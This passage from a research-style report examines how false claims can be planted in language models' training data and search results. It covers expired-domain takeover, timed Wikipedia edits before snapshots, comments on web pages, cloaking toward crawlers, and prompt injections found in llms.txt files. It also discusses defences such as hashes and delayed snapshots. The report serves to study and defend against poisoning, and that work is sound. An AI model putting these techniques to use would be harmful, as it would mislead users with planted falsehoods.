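If the probability argument is right, *N* should be much smaller for the poisoned copy and *H* should be larger. If *N* stayed the same, the defence would have to rely on something other than memory, such as disagreement among the retrieved pages. The fourth step would show whether the effect depends on the matching claim or whether any damage to the model's memory produces it.

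The scoring would need to separate answers that endorse the planted claim from those that only mention it. Dahal and Xiong tested TrustRAG on 100 HotpotQA questions with one planted passage each. The attacker's claim appeared in 60 answers both with and without TrustRAG. When a language model judged whether each answer endorsed the claim, the count was 35 without TrustRAG and 11 with it. Many of the defended answers mentioned the false claim only to question or reject it, which may also explain some of TrustRAG's poor results in the tests by Zhurekbay and colleagues.

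The test would also need more than 100 questions. In Dahal and Xiong's count of answers containing the claim, the 95 per cent confidence interval for TrustRAG's net protection ran from −12 to 13 percentage points, which does not rule out a moderate effect. Researchers could save money by fine-tuning an existing model to state the false claims instead of pretraining two new models. This would test whether the check fails once a model has learned the claims, but not whether an attacker could make a model learn them by planting text on the web.

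## How one web page reaches both training data and live search

An attacker may need only one web page to plant a claim in both the training data and the retrieval corpus. OpenAI has separate crawlers (programs that visit websites and copy their pages) for training and for search, but if a site allows both, OpenAI may use one crawl for both purposes.

Suppose someone publishes a page claiming that the Yangtze is longer than the Nile. On the training path, a crawler copies the page into an archive. Software then extracts the readable text and removes duplicates and low-quality material. If the text survives, a developer may train a model on it months or years later. On the search path, a crawler copies the page into a search index. When a user asks which river is longer, the assistant searches the index and can read and cite the page if it ranks high enough. This can happen soon after publication.

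### Which crawlers collect the page

Common Crawl, a non-profit, publishes a free archive of web pages that developers can download. The archive supplies much of the text for openly developed models, according to *Pravda in the pipeline*, a 2026 audit by the Digital Forensic Research Lab at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, copied 2.14 billion pages between 7 and 20 August 2026, and about a third of the addresses were new to the archive, according to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*. A page that CCBot copies can therefore reach developers who never visit the site.

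The large AI companies also run their own crawlers. OpenAI and Anthropic each use one for training, one for search and one for visiting pages when a user's request calls for it. Google has no separate crawler for training its Gemini models. Its existing crawlers fetch the pages, and a setting called Google-Extended lets site owners refuse some uses of those pages.

| Company | Training | Search | Visits at a user's request |
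|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPTBot | OAI-SearchBot | ChatGPT-User |
| Anthropic | ClaudeBot | Claude-SearchBot | Claude-User |
| Google | Existing crawlers, subject to Google-Extended | Googlebot | Several fetchers, including Google-Agent |

Site owners use a text file, robots.txt, to tell each crawler which parts of a site it may visit. A crawler can ignore the file, but all four organisations say their automatic crawlers respect it. For example, a newspaper could block GPTBot and admit OAI-SearchBot. Its articles could then appear in ChatGPT's search answers, but OpenAI would treat them as off limits for training.

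Page fetches made at a user's request follow looser rules. Google says its fetchers for these requests generally ignore robots.txt, and OpenAI says robots.txt rules may not apply to ChatGPT-User, but Anthropic lets site owners block Claude-User. A page that search crawlers have skipped can therefore still reach some assistants.

The robots.txt file can also point to a sitemap, a list of the site's page addresses. CCBot uses any sitemap it finds there and also follows links from other sites, according to Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The archive holds many pages from the pro-Kremlin Pravda network, and DFRLab attributes this partly to how the network set up its robots.txt files and sitemaps. But a sitemap doesn't guarantee inclusion, because Common Crawl usually archives only a random sample of each site.

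The longer a page stays online, the more chances a crawler has to copy it. If each monthly crawl had a 10 per cent chance of copying the page (an invented figure), the chance of at least one copy in a year would be 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72 per cent. This assumes the crawls are independent, but in practice a crawler that never discovers a site will miss it every time.

### Who opts out of training

A robots.txt file does not protect against poisoners, because they control the file on their own sites and will admit every crawler. Honest publishers use it to refuse training. In August 2024, 35.7 per cent of the world's top 1,000 sites refused GPTBot and 22.1 per cent refused CCBot, according to Originality.AI figures reported by PPC Land, a marketing news site. About 5 per cent had refused GPTBot when OpenAI introduced it a year earlier. The 2024 figures are now two years old.

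Website owners will soon be able to refuse AI training with less work. On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced plans to honour a shared robots.txt entry for this purpose, based on a draft by Kevin Kelley of Anthropic. Search Engine Journal's *Google, Microsoft & OpenAI Plan To Honor Shared AI Training Opt-Out* describes how the companies will apply it. The draft defines training as using content to change a generative model's learned parameters, a definition taken from a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body. The entry therefore does not stop a crawler from visiting a page or a search engine from listing it. Anthropic has begun to recognise the entry, OpenAI plans to do so within months, and Microsoft and Google have set dates in 2027.

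Google plans to treat the shared refusal of training as a refusal of Google-Extended, unless the site has a separate rule for that setting. Google-Extended also covers grounding in the Gemini app, where the model is given material from Google's search index when it answers. A publisher who refuses training would therefore also be excluded from grounding in the app, but would still appear in ordinary Google Search. Microsoft, by contrast, will let publishers refuse training and grounding separately.

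If accurate sites opt out of training but stay in search, the model learns from less text that contradicts a planted claim. What it learned may then conflict with the accurate pages it retrieves, and a strict prior-based check would discard those pages. If the accurate sites also opt out of the assistant's search, it has fewer pages to retrieve that contradict the planted one. The effect would probably be small for river lengths, which many pages mention, and larger for a subject that only a few specialist publishers cover.

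### Wikipedia and Reddit

Wikipedia supplies text for both training and retrieval. The Olmo 3 team trained on a copy of it, and Lewis and colleagues used another copy as the document collection for the first RAG system. Assistants that search the web can also read the current articles. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) points out that an assistant can also cite a page that itself cites Wikipedia. If an assistant finds a claim on three sites, all three may therefore have taken it from the same Wikipedia article.

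Reddit's discussions can reach a model without a crawler. Sadeddine and colleagues cite the site's 2024 agreement with OpenAI as an example of a licensing deal, in which a publisher permits a developer to use its content. Under such a deal, a site's robots.txt file doesn't reliably indicate whether its text is in a company's training data. A post that also appears in search results can affect the same company's assistant through both training and search.

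Neither example shows how heavily a particular commercial model depends on Wikipedia or Reddit. Developers rarely publish full details of their training text, and an assistant's citations show only what it looked up. Both sites are attractive to a poisoner because almost anyone can contribute to them. Volunteers watch both sites and remove false material, but they can't remove it from copies developers have already taken. An attacker could exploit this by editing Wikipedia just before someone copies it, or avoid the volunteers by buying an expired domain that training datasets still list.

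### Where ranking and filtering pull apart

In live search, a page competes for a place among the few documents that the model reads. It must closely match the user's question and be in the index when the user asks. To enter the training data, the page needs to be online only when a crawler visits, but its text must then survive deduplication and quality filters. The finished training set must also contain enough similar text for the model to learn the claim.

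Both paths favour text that a crawler can read easily. Glassbridge, a network of websites run by Chinese public-relations firms, distributes Chinese state media, but many of its pages load their articles with JavaScript, code that runs in the visitor's browser. CCBot doesn't run JavaScript, and DFRLab found no article text in the archived pages it spot-checked. Google's search crawler does run it, so such a page could rank in a Google search even if Common Crawl's copy had no article text.

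Good writing probably helps on both paths too. Quality filters tend to discard crude text, and Fouilhé and colleagues found that models are more likely to accept a false statement from a fluent passage.

Near-identical copies are useful mainly in live search, where they can crowd honest documents out of the model's context, as in PoisonedRAG. Repetition also helps a model remember a claim from training, but deduplication may reduce five copies to one, so an attacker would have to vary the text for the repetition to survive. Varied passages would also be harder for a defence such as TrustRAG to catch by clustering. Near-identical copies may help less in live search on the open web than in experiments, because commercial search engines also try to hide duplicate results, while PoisonedRAG's tests used fixed document collections.

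DFRLab's tests show that the training path is uncertain. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, the opening sentence of a known article and checked whether it continued with the rest. The model reproduced, almost word for word, a 2023 article from the Russian state broadcaster RT that repeated a false claim about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. Common Crawl had also archived nearly 10,000 pages from Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to the Russian influence operation Doppelgänger, but the researchers could not get the model to reproduce any of that material.

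DFRLab concludes that a place in Common Crawl doesn't guarantee a place in a model's training data. That is true, since Meta deduplicates and filters its data before training, but this test can't show where the text from Reliable Russian News was lost, because a model can learn from a document without being able to recite it. The RT result doesn't show where Meta got the text, which could have come from copies on other sites. Reciting an article is also different from giving its claim as the answer to a question.

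### Showing crawlers a different page

Crawlers normally identify themselves when they request a page, so a website can send them different text from what people see. This practice, called cloaking, is an old way of deceiving search engines. OpenAI publishes the names and network addresses of its crawlers, which helps site owners recognise genuine visits but could also help a dishonest owner send those crawlers different text.

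Cloaking would suit an attacker who targets training data. If only the training crawler received the claim about the Yangtze, no human visitor would see it and report it. Cloaking is easier to notice in live search, because a user who opened the cited page would find that it didn't support the answer. An attacker might also try to show the claim to a company's training crawler but not to its search crawler. This wouldn't work reliably with OpenAI, which may use one crawl for both purposes.

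Most of the evidence on AI-specific text comes from related practices. Some sites publish a file called llms.txt for language models to read. Common Crawl analysed 584,107 of these files from its July 2026 crawl and found that a plugin had produced two-thirds of them and that a few contained prompt injections. A few site owners evidently write text to manipulate AI systems, but this isn't cloaking, because anyone can open an llms.txt file. The empty Glassbridge pages show that people and crawlers can receive different content even when nobody seems to have intended it. Neither finding shows how common deliberate cloaking is.

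A developer can look for cloaking by requesting the same page twice, once as the crawler and once as an ordinary browser from an address the site won't recognise. Outsiders can make a similar comparison for Common Crawl, because its archived copies are public, but not for text that OpenAI or Anthropic collects privately. They have to allow for the possibility that a page may have been updated between the two visits.

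A crawler's name alone doesn't prove who sent it. Common Crawl's *CCBot* page warns that other crawlers falsely use the name, and advises site owners to check the crawler's network address. A site that showed altered text to any crawler calling itself CCBot would therefore also show it to impostors, including any researcher who used the name to test the site.

### The months between publication and training

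OpenAI says its search results take around 24 hours to reflect a change to a site's robots.txt file. This shows how often the system updates, but how quickly a new page appears depends on when a crawler finds it.

Collecting training text can also be quick. Common Crawl released its August 2026 archive four days after the crawl ended. Most of the delay comes afterwards, while developers prepare the data, train the model and test it. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, but its training text contains little or nothing from after December 2023, its knowledge cutoff. Some training text can be much older than the model, as Olmo 3's copy of Wikipedia was.

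Suppose the page about the Yangtze went online on 1 August 2026. A model that finished training in June cannot have learned the claim from it. If an assistant using that model retrieves the page in September, the model's most likely answer from memory is still the Nile, so for now the attack is ordinary corpus poisoning.

A model trained on the August archive might reach users in 2027. If the model has learned the claim and the search index still contains a page that makes it, a prior-based check may accept that page. The indexed page doesn't have to be the archived one. An attacker could plant the training text first and publish a page for search only when newer models were in use. But the attacker usually won't know which archives a developer has used or whether the text survived the filters.

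While older and newer models are both in use, the same search result could be harmless with one model and dangerous with another. An older model won't have learned a claim planted after its training cutoff, unless someone planted it earlier too, but a newer model may have learned it in training.

The delay also limits what researchers can measure. DFRLab could not properly test whether Llama 3.1 405B had memorised articles from the Pravda network, because most of them were published after the model's training cutoff. Finding no planted claims in the models available today is therefore weak evidence that models still in training are free of them.

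### Taking the page down

Once someone has identified a site as a source of false pages, an assistant's operator can block retrieval from its domain, starting with the next question. The block won't affect copies of the claim on other domains, but the operator can block those domains as it finds them.

Blocking the domain does not remove the claim from a model that has already learned it. DFRLab says the only fix is a full retraining, which is extremely expensive. Sadeddine and colleagues describe the same problem with personal information, which a model may repeat after the person has removed it from the web. They also point to research on knowledge editing, which tries to change particular facts in a trained model, so full retraining may not be the only fix.

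Deleting the page doesn't remove existing copies, either. In its 2026 audit, DFRLab could still find Common Crawl's 2023 copies of the RT article. Training refusals have the same limit. Anthropic says that blocking ClaudeBot covers only a site's future material. The new shared entry doesn't affect content that companies have already collected, according to TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan*.

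An assistant that runs on a poisoned model may go on rejecting accurate pages about the Nile even after its operator blocks the false page. Replacing the model lets the prior-based check rely on unpoisoned knowledge again, even if the false page stays in the index. Removing a document from the archive before training is far easier than removing its effects from a model afterward. For this reason, DFRLab recommends auditing shared archives such as Common Crawl. It considers smaller developers and makers of open models most exposed, because they rely more on public data and are less likely to filter it rigorously.

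## Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots as routes into training data

Someone who publishes a false page usually can't tell whether any training set will include it. Earlier poisoning research mostly avoided this problem by assuming the poison was already in the data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) looked for cases where an attacker could know in advance what a dataset would collect.

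"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" describes two ways to poison training data. Split-view poisoning targets datasets that are lists of web addresses. An attacker can take over a listed address after its owner lets it lapse, then change the content there. Frontrunning targets datasets built from copies of a site that anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia. If the copies are made on a predictable schedule, an attacker can edit a page just before it is copied.

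### Buying an address that a dataset already lists

LAION-400M and COYO-700M are collections of about 400 million and 750 million captioned pictures, used to train image models. Because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, the maintainers of such datasets publish a list of web addresses and captions rather than the pictures themselves. Each user then downloads the pictures from the original sites.

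Site owners rent their domain names by the year. If an owner stops paying, someone else can rent the name and put new files at the old addresses. The dataset's list of addresses and captions stays the same, so anyone who downloads the pictures afterwards gets the new owner's files with the original captions. An attacker who keeps the domain doesn't need to know when a download will happen.

Carlini and colleagues checked every domain in ten datasets of this kind in May and August 2022. Between 0.29 and 6.48 per cent of the pictures in each dataset were on expired domains. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, about 41,000 or 75,000 pictures respectively. For $10,000, the attacker could have controlled at least 0.02 per cent of any of the ten, and 0.79 per cent of the most exposed, a small collection of faces. When the researchers repeated the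 calculation with July 2023 prices and a budget of $1,000, the share an attacker could have controlled ranged from 0.01 to 0.61 per cent.

Older lists of web addresses contain more expired domains, but new lists are also vulnerable. On the day COYO-700M came out, an attacker could have bought control of 0.15 per cent of it for less than $10,000, because its makers had spent nearly a year collecting the addresses and some domains had expired in that time.

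A takeover affects only people who download the pictures afterwards. To find out how many still did, the researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset and recorded the requests. They counted a download only if a single network address requested at least 90 per cent of the listed pictures on their domains and made few other requests there. This strict measure gave more than 800 downloads in six months. Their server returned an error for every picture request, so they poisoned nobody's data.

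The researchers also checked whether anyone had already used the attack by looking for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. In CC3M, a dataset of 3.3 million captioned pictures, the only real match was a domain reseller showing advertisements. They found no case in LAION-400M, but they inspected only a few thousand of the more than four million domains with at least one altered picture. The search covered downloads up to August 2022, so it cannot rule out later attacks.

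To test whether such a small share could matter, they trained an image model on an altered private copy of LAION-400M. For each of ten target words, such as "apple", they replaced 1,000 pictures that had the word in their captions with copies of a single unrelated picture. The model then gave the unrelated picture the wrong label for six of the ten words. The attack worked even though a domain's new owner cannot change the captions.

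### What a bought domain can do to a text archive

Unlike these picture datasets, text archives such as Common Crawl store the pages themselves, so someone who buys a domain today can't alter the copies in earlier archives. Starting with the crawler's next visit, though, the new owner's text can enter each new archive for as long as they keep the domain, and no editor reviews it. They could also add links that lead the crawler to more pages. Carlini and colleagues describe this attack in an appendix but did not try it.

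Text in a Common Crawl archive can end up in many places. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) lists FineWeb, C4 and DCLM-baseline as public text datasets that draw on the archive. However, the $60 price does not apply to them, because it is for entries in a finished list whose users try to download everything on it. Buying a domain that Common Crawl once visited gives the attacker only an address that the crawler already knows. The crawler may not return, and dataset builders may filter out what it collects.

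One domain accounted for over 90 per cent of the crawler's recorded visits to the domains the researchers had bought, and the crawler seemed to give lower priority to addresses that had failed in several crawls. The researchers' error messages may have reduced the number of visits, so a site with working pages might attract more.

An attacker can also reach the archive without an expired domain, by registering a new one or by posting comments on other people's pages, which *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) investigates. An expired domain may save time because other sites already link to it.

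Carlini and colleagues calculate that one megabyte of text, roughly the length of two novels, would make up about 2.5 billionths of a Common Crawl archive. CC-100 is a much smaller dataset selected from Common Crawl and sorted by language. If the megabyte were included, it would make up 0.0012 per cent of the English text but 9.1 per cent of the text in Oromo, a language spoken mainly in Ethiopia. A false claim in Oromo would therefore appear alongside a much smaller amount of accurate text than the same claim in English.

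In coordinated poisoning, a bought domain also has an advantage over a false Wikipedia edit because its page stays available to live search, while the edit usually doesn't last.

### Editing Wikipedia just before the snapshot

Wikipedia tells dataset builders to use its published snapshots instead of crawling the live site. Snapshots of English Wikipedia come out twice a month. When editors revert an edit, they do so within about five minutes half the time, so vandalism made at a random time will probably be gone before the next snapshot.

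But the timing is predictable. When Carlini and colleagues studied the process, the software took nearly a day to copy English Wikipedia and went through the articles in a fixed order at a similar pace each time. An attacker could estimate when it would reach a given article and edit the article shortly beforehand. If someone changed the Nile's length at noon, the software copied the article at 12:30, and an editor corrected it at 1:00, the live article would be right again but the snapshot would permanently keep the false figure.

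The researchers estimated how often this would work without making any edits. They used Wikipedia's public records in four steps:

1. They worked out when the software had copied each article for a past snapshot. The snapshot includes some edits and misses later ones, so the copying must have happened in between. Comparing articles copied one after another narrowed the possible error to 27 minutes on average.
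2. They assumed that the software would reach each article about as long after the start as it had the time before. Most of these predictions were within about 30 minutes of the time they later reconstructed.
3. They measured how long reversions took, using all edits from January 2021 to June 2022. They recognised reversions from words in the editors' comments and assumed that each one undid the edit just before it. About 32 per cent took more than an hour.
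4. They combined the timing errors with the reversion times to estimate how many edits would survive until the copying.

The last step uses this formula, in slightly simplified notation:

*A*(*a*) = (1/*N*) Σ [1 − *r*ᵢ(*a*)] · [1 − *L*ᵢ(*a*)]

*N* is the number of articles, and the sum runs over all of them. The attacker edits each article at its predicted copying time plus an adjustment *a*, which is negative if the edit comes before that time. *r*ᵢ(*a*) is the probability that an editor reverts the edit to article *i* before the software copies the article. *L*ᵢ(*a*) is 1 if the edit comes too late for the snapshot and 0 otherwise. An earlier edit is less likely to miss the snapshot but gives editors longer to notice it. The best of the adjustments the researchers tried gave *A* = 0.065, or 6.5 per cent.

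The researchers made cautious assumptions. They counted an edit as too late if it came after the earliest time the software could have copied the article, but treated it as open to reversion until the latest such time. This helps explain why the result is so far below 32 per cent. The reversion times also come only from edits that somebody undid, so they leave out false edits that nobody noticed. However, the estimate may be too high in one respect, because the researchers picked the best adjustment with hindsight, though they think an attacker could come close by studying more past snapshots.

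Poisoning 6.5 per cent of English Wikipedia would mean editing every one of its millions of articles in about a day. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that edit limits and bans would probably prevent this. For an attacker with one claim to plant, the figure is more useful as the average chance, about one in fifteen, that a single well-timed edit reaches the snapshot. The chance for a particular article depends on how closely editors watch it.

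The researchers repeated the analysis for 35 other languages, and 22 of those Wikipedias were easier to poison than the English one. The estimates ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 per cent, with a median of 8.2. Smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy, which makes it easier to predict when each article will be copied. Multilingual datasets also tend to rely more on Wikipedia than English ones do.

A frontrunning edit that editors soon revert reaches only one snapshot. An edit that appeared only in a copy from April 2023, for instance, would have missed Olmo 3, which used a copy from March.

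Once the edit is reverted, an assistant that searches the web will find the right answer in the live article, so the attacker needs another page to plant the false claim for retrieval. But some RAG systems search a stored snapshot of Wikipedia, as the original RAG system by Lewis and colleagues did. If a developer trained a model on the same snapshot, one edit could put the false claim in both the model's training data and the documents it retrieves.

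The error could also spread to sources that look separate from Wikipedia. DBpedia, a database of facts that researchers use to answer questions and train models, takes its contents from Wikipedia snapshots. A defence that checked an answer against DBpedia might therefore find the planted claim there.

### How much of a language model's data this could reach

Zhang and colleagues use the 6.5 per cent estimate to argue that an attacker could realistically poison 0.1 per cent of a model's pretraining data, the share they use in most of their experiments. They put Wikipedia at 4.3 per cent of the data for OLMo, the predecessor of Olmo 3. They multiply the two percentages and conclude that an attacker could poison up to 0.27 per cent of the whole dataset through Wikipedia alone.

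The estimate that Wikipedia makes up 4.3 per cent of the dataset looks too high. Zhang and colleagues trained on 100 billion tokens, which they describe as about 5 per cent of the full dataset. The full dataset would then contain about 2 trillion tokens, 86 billion of them from Wikipedia. But English Wikipedia has only about 5 billion words, or perhaps 6.5 billion tokens. Counted once, it would make up about 0.3 per cent of the dataset, and the share of the dataset open to frontrunning would be about 0.02 per cent, a fifth of the share poisoned in their main experiments.

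Developers often give Wikipedia extra weight, which raises the share of training data that an attacker could poison. Carlini and colleagues put Wikipedia at 1.5 per cent of the Pile, an open dataset from 2020, and 6.5 per cent of that is about 0.1 per cent of the total. But this calculation treats each poisoned article as if the attacker had written all of it, while the 6.5 per cent estimate counts any article in which one edit survives. Frontrunning therefore looks like a poor way to control a fixed share of a large training set. It would be more useful if a small number of documents were enough to poison a model, whatever the size of the dataset.

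Edits that Wikipedia's editors accept don't need to be timed to a particular snapshot, because they appear in every later one. In *Small edits, large models*, Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) studied a volunteer group that adds sourced material about animal welfare to articles on subjects such as fast-food chains. One of the three researchers belongs to the group. The group's 125 tracked edits covered 115 articles, and the researchers describe the edits as factual and within Wikipedia's rules.

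They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, on 118 passages from these edits. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, fell from 11.9 to 8.4 on animal-welfare text. A copy trained on other Wikipedia text scored 12.4.

Brazilek and colleagues conclude that a small editing campaign measurably shapes how language models handle a topic, but their experiment supports a narrower claim. They fine-tuned the model only on the group's passages, which would be a minute fraction of a real pretraining set, and it is unclear whether the test passages were separate from the training ones. They also measured how well the model predicted text, not how it answered users. The edits show that an organised group can keep its chosen material in Wikipedia. Keeping a false claim there would be harder, because other editors can check the sources.

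### Checking files and delaying snapshots

Cryptographic hashes are a straightforward defence against split-view poisoning. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes at all. The maintainer records each picture's hash when compiling the list, and the download program computes the hash again and discards any picture that doesn't match. An attacker who buys the domain later can't produce a different picture with the same hash.

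Checking pictures against their original hashes also rejects those that websites have changed for harmless reasons, such as resizing. When Carlini and colleagues downloaded CC3M again in 2023, 2.9 million of the original 3.3 million pictures were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so a user who enforced the check would be left with a third of the original dataset. Perceptual hashes tolerate small changes, but an attacker can design a poisoned picture whose perceptual hash matches the original's.

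Publishing hashes is also not enough if nobody checks them. Two of the older face datasets already had hashes, but among the six most popular download scripts for each, the researchers found only one that checked them. Reviewers for the security conference that accepted the paper in 2024 objected that the attack works only where standard protections are missing. The researchers replied that every large dataset of the previous decade lacked those protections.

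They informed the maintainers of all ten datasets, and six now come with hashes. They also added an option to check hashes to img2dataset, the program that made about three-quarters of the requests to their domains. Both measures are voluntary, and three datasets released after the paper first appeared had no hashes.

Hashes offer little protection when an attacker buys a domain in Common Crawl. The crawler has no approved earlier version to compare with the new page, and legitimate pages also change often. Carlini and colleagues suggest that developers could trust only content that appears on many sites, but an attacker could publish the same content on many sites.

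They propose two changes to Wikipedia's snapshots. One is to copy the articles in random order over a longer period, so that an attacker can't predict when the software will reach a page. Since reversions take 2.5 hours on average, they calculate that random copying over 24 hours would protect 1 − 2.5/24, or about 90 per cent, of articles. The roughly 10 per cent left exposed can't be compared directly with the 6.5 per cent in the main estimate, because the two figures rest on different assumptions. The calculation also assumes that the attacker doesn't restore the edit from another account.

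The other change is to delay each snapshot's release and first apply corrections from trusted editors. According to the researchers' data, a five-minute delay would catch about 50 per cent of the edits that editors eventually revert, and a one-day delay about 90 per cent. Neither change would stop a false claim that editors overlook, and articles with little activity and small-language Wikipedias would remain easier targets.

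Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out, but Carlini and colleagues do not report any change to the snapshots, and it is unclear whether Wikimedia has changed them since. In May 2025 the American cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and international partners issued guidance on protecting AI data, introduced in CISA's *AI Data Security*. The guidance warns about both expired domains and snapshots like Wikipedia's, according to CADE's *Global intelligence and cybersecurity agencies issue joint AI data security framework*. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025) describes the recommendations as meant mainly for government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, so they may have little effect on the people who build training sets.

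A developer could protect a model from most frontrunning without waiting for Wikimedia to act. Wikipedia's edit history is public, so a developer who uses a snapshot months after its release can see which edits in it were later reverted. Software could remove those edits before training, using much the same records that Carlini and colleagues used to measure the attack.

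## Comment sections, data filters and the odds that planted text survives

Many websites let readers post comments, so an attacker can add text to a page without owning the site. A comment under a travel article might claim that the Yangtze is longer than the Nile. If a crawler later copies the page, the comment may enter a training set along with the article.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, a paper from July 2026, Victoria Graf and colleagues use a method called HALFLIFE to estimate the inclusion probability, the chance that a document placed on the web ends up in a finished training set. They assume an attacker who can post on websites as any visitor can and run the filtering software that some developers publish. The attacker doesn't know which pages a crawler will copy and has no access to the developer's data.

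### From a comment box to a training set

HALFLIFE multiplies three probabilities:

P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered)

P(injectable) is the chance that an outsider can add text to a page. P(captured) is the chance that the added text survives when a crawler copies the page and software extracts the readable text. P(not filtered) is the chance that the extracted text passes the developer's filters.

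The researchers took 181,857 pages from a Common Crawl archive of late 2025 and found comments on 3.4 per cent of them. To avoid posting anything on real websites, they replaced the comments in the archived copies with planted questions and answers averaging 37.5 words. They then extracted the text with Resiliparse, the program the Olmo 3 team used, and 71.9 per cent of the planted comments survived.

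The remaining pages went through three filters from the Olmo 3 project:

- Heuristic filters are fixed rules. They drop pages from blocked addresses, pages that are too short or too long, and pages with too many symbols or too much repetition.
- The language filter keeps pages that a small classifier identifies as English and that contain at least two common English words.
- The quality filter drops pages that score below a threshold for their topic. Ettinger and colleagues trained it to favour text that resembles clear explanations and conversations with AI assistants over ordinary web text.

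The table applies these rates to a million crawled pages.

| Step | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---:|---:|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Heuristic filters | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| Language filter | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| Quality filter | 47.1% | 1,300 |

The three filters together pass 5.5 per cent of the pages, so the inclusion probability is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13 per cent. The paper's introduction gives 0.15 per cent, with no explanation of the difference.

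The filters remove most pages for reasons that have little to do with the planted text. When the researchers left the original comments in place, 7.2 per cent of pages passed, compared with 5.5 per cent with planted comments, a difference they do not consider significant. The heuristic and language filters also discard most ordinary pages. These filters kept 15 per cent of 252.6 billion documents in the Olmo 3 project and 12 per cent of the pages with planted comments.

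### How much of the training data is exposed

Graf and colleagues compare their 0.13 per cent with Wikipedia, which supplies 0.067 per cent of the documents in the Olmo 3 data pool, and conclude that comments could affect more documents than all of Wikipedia. However, the comment figure is a share of crawled pages, while the Wikipedia figure is a share of the documents left after heuristic filtering and deduplication.

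The gap is larger when measured in documents. For Olmo 3, 0.13 per cent of the crawled documents would be over 300 million, while the pool contains only 6.67 million documents from Wikipedia and Wikibooks. Deduplication would reduce the 300 million considerably. It made no difference in the HALFLIFE test, but that test used a sample from one crawl, which contains few copies of the same page. The Olmo 3 team combined 104 crawls, and deduplication removed three-quarters of the web documents that had passed the earlier filters.

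Deduplication could even help an attacker. When the Olmo 3 team found near-identical pages, they kept the one with the latest crawl date. If someone had added a false comment to an old article, the copy with the comment could replace the earlier one.

The comparison with Wikipedia shows how much of a training set contains text from strangers, but not how much one attacker could control. To affect all 300 million documents, an attacker would have to comment on every page with comments, and each comment would add only a few dozen words to a page about something else.

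### How many pages an attacker would have to try

For *n* poisoned documents to survive, an attacker has to try about *n* / P(include) pages. Graf and colleagues use 250 as their main example because that many documents were enough to plant a backdoor in an experiment described in the next section. If P(include) is 0.13 per cent, 250 surviving documents would take roughly 190,000 attempts. That count includes all the pages that have no comments, and only about 6,500 of the attempts would place a comment.

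Several obstacles could raise the number of attempts an attacker needs, including account requirements. In a separate count in the paper's appendix, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments accepted posts from people without an account. If the attacker couldn't use the others, getting 250 documents to survive would take more than 800,000 attempts. This figure is rough because an attacker could register accounts and because the appendix lists more pages with comments than the main sample has pages in total.

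A comment form also doesn't guarantee that a comment will appear. About 85 per cent of the pages with comments use WordPress, a program for running websites. According to WordPress' *Comment moderation*, the software tests each new comment and holds any that fail until the site's administrator approves them. Graf and colleagues posted comments on their own test copies of WordPress with default settings, but this doesn't show how many real sites would publish them. HALFLIFE starts with pages the crawler has already copied, but a real comment would reach the archive only if the crawler came back after someone posted it.

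The effort depends even more on whether a fixed number of documents is enough. If a planted claim instead had to make up 0.001 per cent of the training text, the lowest share in the models that Graf and colleagues trained, an attacker would need about 59 million tokens in Olmo 3's training text. That is over a million surviving comments of 50 tokens each. The attacker would have to try roughly 900 million pages, about two-fifths as many as Common Crawl copied in August 2026.

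Scattered comments would probably do little for the retrieval half of a coordinated attack. A travel article with one comment about rivers is unlikely to rank high when a user asks whether the Yangtze is longer than the Nile, so the attacker would need another page for live search to find.

### Why advertisements fail

Advertisers also place text on other people's pages, often through automated networks that don't ask the site owner to approve each one. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages and found no text advertisements. About 93 per cent of the slots were empty, because the advertisements load through JavaScript, which CCBot doesn't run.

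A crawler that runs JavaScript would not change the result much. The researchers reloaded 10,000 pages in a browser that runs JavaScript, and most of the advertising slots filled. But 76 per cent of the slots displayed the advertisement in a frame, a separate document that the browser keeps apart from the page's own text. Another 5.6 per cent added text to the page, but that text was topic suggestions from Google and stray computer code, none of it written by an advertiser.

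P(captured) is therefore close to zero for automated ads, even though they appear on a great many pages. The study did not cover sponsored articles and other ads that publishers place themselves. The text of these ads may be part of the page, so the result does not rule them out as a route into training data.

### What the filters miss

Data filters are a poor defence against false claims because developers built them for another purpose. According to *FLUX* (2026), most methods of preparing Common Crawl data are similar and use general rules about repetition, language and quality to remove text with little information. A fluent false sentence doesn't break any of those rules.

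Graf and colleagues had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, write comments containing false claims and revise them over several rounds, using the filter results as feedback. One comment that passed the filters contained the claim that gravity does not exist in Australia. The revisions didn't significantly improve the comments' survival. Since the filters evaluate whole pages, rewording one comment probably makes little difference.

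*Anti-AI in the Wild* tested the filters on whole documents from Poison Fountain, a service that opponents of AI use to feed crawlers text and code with deliberate errors. One sample is a fluent baseball report about a team that doesn't exist. Human reviewers found errors in 66.5 per cent of the code they reviewed. The filters for StarCoder2, an open programming model, passed 93.6 per cent of the service's code, compared with 95.0 per cent of ordinary code from the hosting site GitHub. Of the reviewed code that passed, 65.2 per cent had errors, so the filters barely reduced the share of faulty code.

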